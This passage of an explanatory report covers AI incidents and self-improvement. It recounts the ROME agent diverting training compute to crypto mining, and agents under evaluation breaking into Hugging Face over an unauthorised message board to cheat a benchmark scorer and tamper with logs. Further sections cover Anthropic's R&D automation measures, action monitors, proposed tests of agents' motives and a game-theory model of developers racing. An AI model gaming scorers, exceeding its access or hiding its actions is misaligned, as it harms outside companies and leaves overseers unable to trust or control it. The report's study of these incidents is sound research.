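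Mining would be a means, then, only if ROME had a goal beyond the task and expected to use the coins later. A simpler possibility is that mining was one of the many actions, some of them pointless, that reinforcement learning makes a model try. ROME may also have been following a familiar pattern, since text about servers and intrusions often mentions mining. Evidence that it tried to keep or spend the coins would favour the idea that mining was a means. The simpler explanations would be more likely if it ignored the coins. Whatever the cause, its developers lost computing power that they had meant for training.

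### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

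METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the scoring program decided whether their answers counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's earlier account that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. So they needed to know what the scorer would accept far more than they needed another set of answers.

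Of the three incidents, this is the clearest case of agents seeking something as a means to an end. They sought access to another company's systems because it might give them information that could get their cheats accepted. Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to value information applies exactly here. Unlike ROME's coins, the access and information had an obvious use in the agents' task.

It is less clear why a good score mattered so much to them. If training had made them as sensitive to a grader as the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested, they might have wanted the score for its own sake or pursued it from habit. Either could lead them to seek access that would help them get it. The break-in therefore doesn't show that they had any goal beyond the evaluation, or that they would have kept their access to Hugging Face's systems once the scorer accepted their work.

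The setting may also have contributed, since an agent whose task is to exploit software could mistake a real company for part of the exercise. That can't be the whole explanation, because at least one agent saw the problem and refused to take part. In a passage quoted in the comments on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, it recognised that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and called this malicious.

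The 700 participants' choices also cannot be treated as 700 separate decisions, because the agents could read one another's messages. A few may have come up with the plan, and the rest may have joined work already under way. An agent that would never start a break-in might still help with one when hundreds of others are treating it as part of the job. The 58 per cent participation rate is therefore weaker evidence of a shared propensity than it would be if each agent had decided alone.

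The investigation had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong page still objected to the restrictive terms of access and called for the kind of independence that official accident investigators have.

According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the agents' motives and how training produced them. For the Hugging Face case, it would be useful to rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and give the agents a full description of the scorer. If they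 broke in only to learn how the scorer worked, they should not break into the copy of Hugging Face.

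## Do current AI systems choose to improve themselves?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were seeking access and information, not trying to improve themselves. Many other AI systems do work on improving AI, because their developers tell them to. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Companies publish a good deal about this assigned work, but it is much harder to find out whether any system would seek improvement without being told to.

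### Improvement that people order

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. It also says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

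One of Anthropic's regular tests comes close to having a model improve AI systems like itself. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

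Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

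People are still better than AI systems at choosing what to work on. To see whether this is changing, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that won 64 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent of an even mix, so it would still choose worse than the researchers overall.

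In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

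According to Mint, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A change in how the rater interpreted "most of a task" between February and August could account for part of the rise, but the rise is too large for that to explain all of it.

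"While a person supervises" can also describe very different arrangements. Conitzer worries about a process in which people only approve each step, and do so because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them with a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already defer to simple systems in a familiar setting, researchers may find it hard to overrule a very capable one on the design of its successor. People would still have ordered the improvement, but the AI would have decided most of what it involved.

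OpenAI is aiming at the same kind of automation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Outsiders can learn little from this target about how much of OpenAI's research AI does today. OpenAI also said in its September 2026 post on automating research that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), which suggests that a developer can interrupt the process when it chooses to.

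### How much faster AI development has become

A company could give AI a quarter of its research and still make progress no faster, for instance if people had to redo most of the work. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

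Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as if the staff had worked 1.55 times as fast. It also predicts that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

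METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, without relying on the staff's impressions. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

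The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

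METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress has doubled, this means the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Company staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

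METR also collected self-reports, which are even higher than those from March. According to The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be true of the tasks they had in mind even if overall progress only doubled. Suppose AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and does nothing for the other 45 per cent. A project that used to take 100 days then takes about 50, and however fast the AI became, the project could never take less than 45. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it because people now have more code to review than they can easily manage.

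Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns whether the loop can sustain itself. A doubled pace shows that today's models help to build the next ones, but not that each generation will add as much as the one before. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that research judgement will be as easy to automate as coding was, which the test with the 127 good decisions gives some reason to doubt.

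Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

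In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Improvement that nobody asked for

Everything measured so far is compatible with Claude having no interest in becoming more capable. An agent told to speed up training code will make the same edits whether it is only following instructions or also wants its successor to be faster. The index could rise from 26 to 60 per cent and researchers still would not know which was true. Even AL5 would not settle the question, because people could instruct a system to look for problems and fix them.

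Conitzer's small trial has the same limitation. The AI became "excited" (his quotation marks) in response to his request to improve the language model it had trained for him. It also had nothing to gain, since it could not use the small model to think better. Conitzer treats the trial as evidence that an AI is able to carry out many of the necessary steps on its own, though not that it can have radically new ideas. He adds that companies can give better models far more computing power than an ordinary user gets, and that a few improvements in method might be enough for an AI to train something more powerful than itself.

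Some experiments bear on motive but don't isolate it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, models without special training nearly always left decisions about their successor to the operator, which counts against a strong default desire to shape it. The models in Stroganov's study rewrote their own prompts, but he had assigned them that task, just as a control program triggers every change in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *PropensityBench* groups self-modification with copying and deployment, so a model with a high score might have no particular interest in improving itself.

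Records of agents at work inside AI companies could be more informative than any of these. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A blocked decision might be a careless command or an attempt to alter a training run, so we can't tell from the total how often agents tried to change themselves, if they ever did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track incidents in which AI systems subvert AI research. Those records would help show whether agents choose to improve themselves if they also included what each agent was trying to change and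 whether anyone had told it to.

Today's agents may also have little reason to seek the most dramatic kind of improvement, which is retraining. By the break-even formula, a change is not worthwhile if it takes longer than the time the agent has left. An agent with ten hours of work left cannot benefit from a training run that takes weeks, however good the resulting model. It would have reason to interfere with the run only if it cared about something beyond its current job, such as what its successor will do. So if current agents never tampered with training, that would be weak evidence about how a future agent that manages a project for years would behave.

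Smaller improvements can save time within a single job, and researchers could test whether agents make them for that reason. Suppose an agent can spend an hour writing itself a tool that makes the rest of its work 25 per cent faster. Writing the tool helps only if the agent has more than five hours left. With ten hours left, an agent that writes the tool first gets through 11.25 hours' worth of work, but with four hours left it gets through only 3.75. An agent that writes the tool when it has ten hours but not when it has four is treating improvement as a means. One that writes it both times may be acting from habit, or may want better tools for their own sake. The researchers would have to leave the tool out of the instructions and repeat the test with several quite different jobs, since the argument is about agents with different goals.

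Simply asking a model whether it would like to be more capable is easier than testing it, but provides little evidence of what it would choose. Its training data includes many stories in which AI systems want to become more capable, and *Alignment Pretraining* found that such text can change what a model chooses. Training also rewards answers that people approve of, so if developers reward modest answers, the model will probably give them regardless of what it would do with access to its own code. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. If a model says yes both when asked whether it wants to improve and when asked whether it is content as it is, its answers show only that it tends to agree.

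A model's stated preference for self-improvement would be more convincing if the model had to give something up to act on it. Researchers could offer an agent a choice between finishing its task and receiving an upgrade that is useless for that task. An agent that repeatedly chose the upgrade would be showing a preference for improvement itself, at least if it understood the offer and did not think its ambition was being tested. Improvement would then be a final goal for the agent, whereas Omohundro predicts that agents will seek it as a means to other goals.

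### When developers race

Recursive self-improvement may happen even if no AI chooses it. Salib expects many AIs to decline to improve themselves because a successor might not share their goals, but a company that fears its rivals may never give them the choice. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some people described the developers' situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Others disagreed, so Conitzer worked out a two-player game to see when the description fits.

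Each player, which could be a company or a country, either starts recursive self-improvement or refrains. Starting it is worth 1 to the player who does so and nothing to the other. It also does expected damage r to both. If both start, Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up to 2r. One player's payoffs are then:

| | The rival starts | The rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| The player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
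| The player refrains | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the rival does, so both players start if r is below 1. Each then ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r lies between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, for example, both players start and each loses 1/2. At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. At r = 3/2, neither should start, because starting would lower a player's own result by 1/2 whether or not the rival had started.

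A second attempt might add no risk. Suppose that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. The damage is then r whether one player starts or both do. At r = 3/2, a player whose rival refrains does better to refrain too, getting 0 instead of −1/2. If the rival starts, the player suffers the damage either way, and loses 1/2 by starting but 3/2 by refraining. Both starting and both refraining are therefore stable, a pattern game theorists call a Stag Hunt.

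Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, the same reasoning gives the middle column below.

| r | Damage adds up fully | A second attempt adds half | A second attempt adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
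| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does | Both start or neither does |

Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who share a house whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, and either one's candle could burn down the whole building. If one neighbour is going to light candles regardless, the other gains nothing by refraining. Conitzer finds it odd that both would light candles when they could both refrain, and suggests that they drifted into it. They had always lit tiny candles safely, and they kept up the habit when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone continuing development.

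The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company has a reason to break its promise to hold back even if it trusts its rivals completely, so an agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, an agreement mainly needs to assure each company that the others will hold back. With r = 3/2 and no added damage from a second attempt, a player does better to refrain as long as it thinks the chance of its rival starting is less than 1/3. If r were 10, that threshold would be 90 per cent. So players need much less trust in each other to hold back if they agree that the danger is very great.

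Real developers disagree about r, which the game leaves out. A developer that puts r at 1/4 will go ahead even when its rival, which puts r at 3/2, would rather neither did. Starting is also seldom the single decision that the game treats it as, and Anthropic's gradual move from people to agents illustrates this. Conitzer points out, though, that developers could make it a single decision by drawing a clear line. The game also leaves out the AI's own preferences.

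Anthropic's stated position matches that of a player in a Stag Hunt. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and argues that a pause by one company alone would achieve much less. But a pause would be hard to verify. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. A company that can't see what its rivals are training can't easily be sure that the chance of their going ahead is below 1/3.
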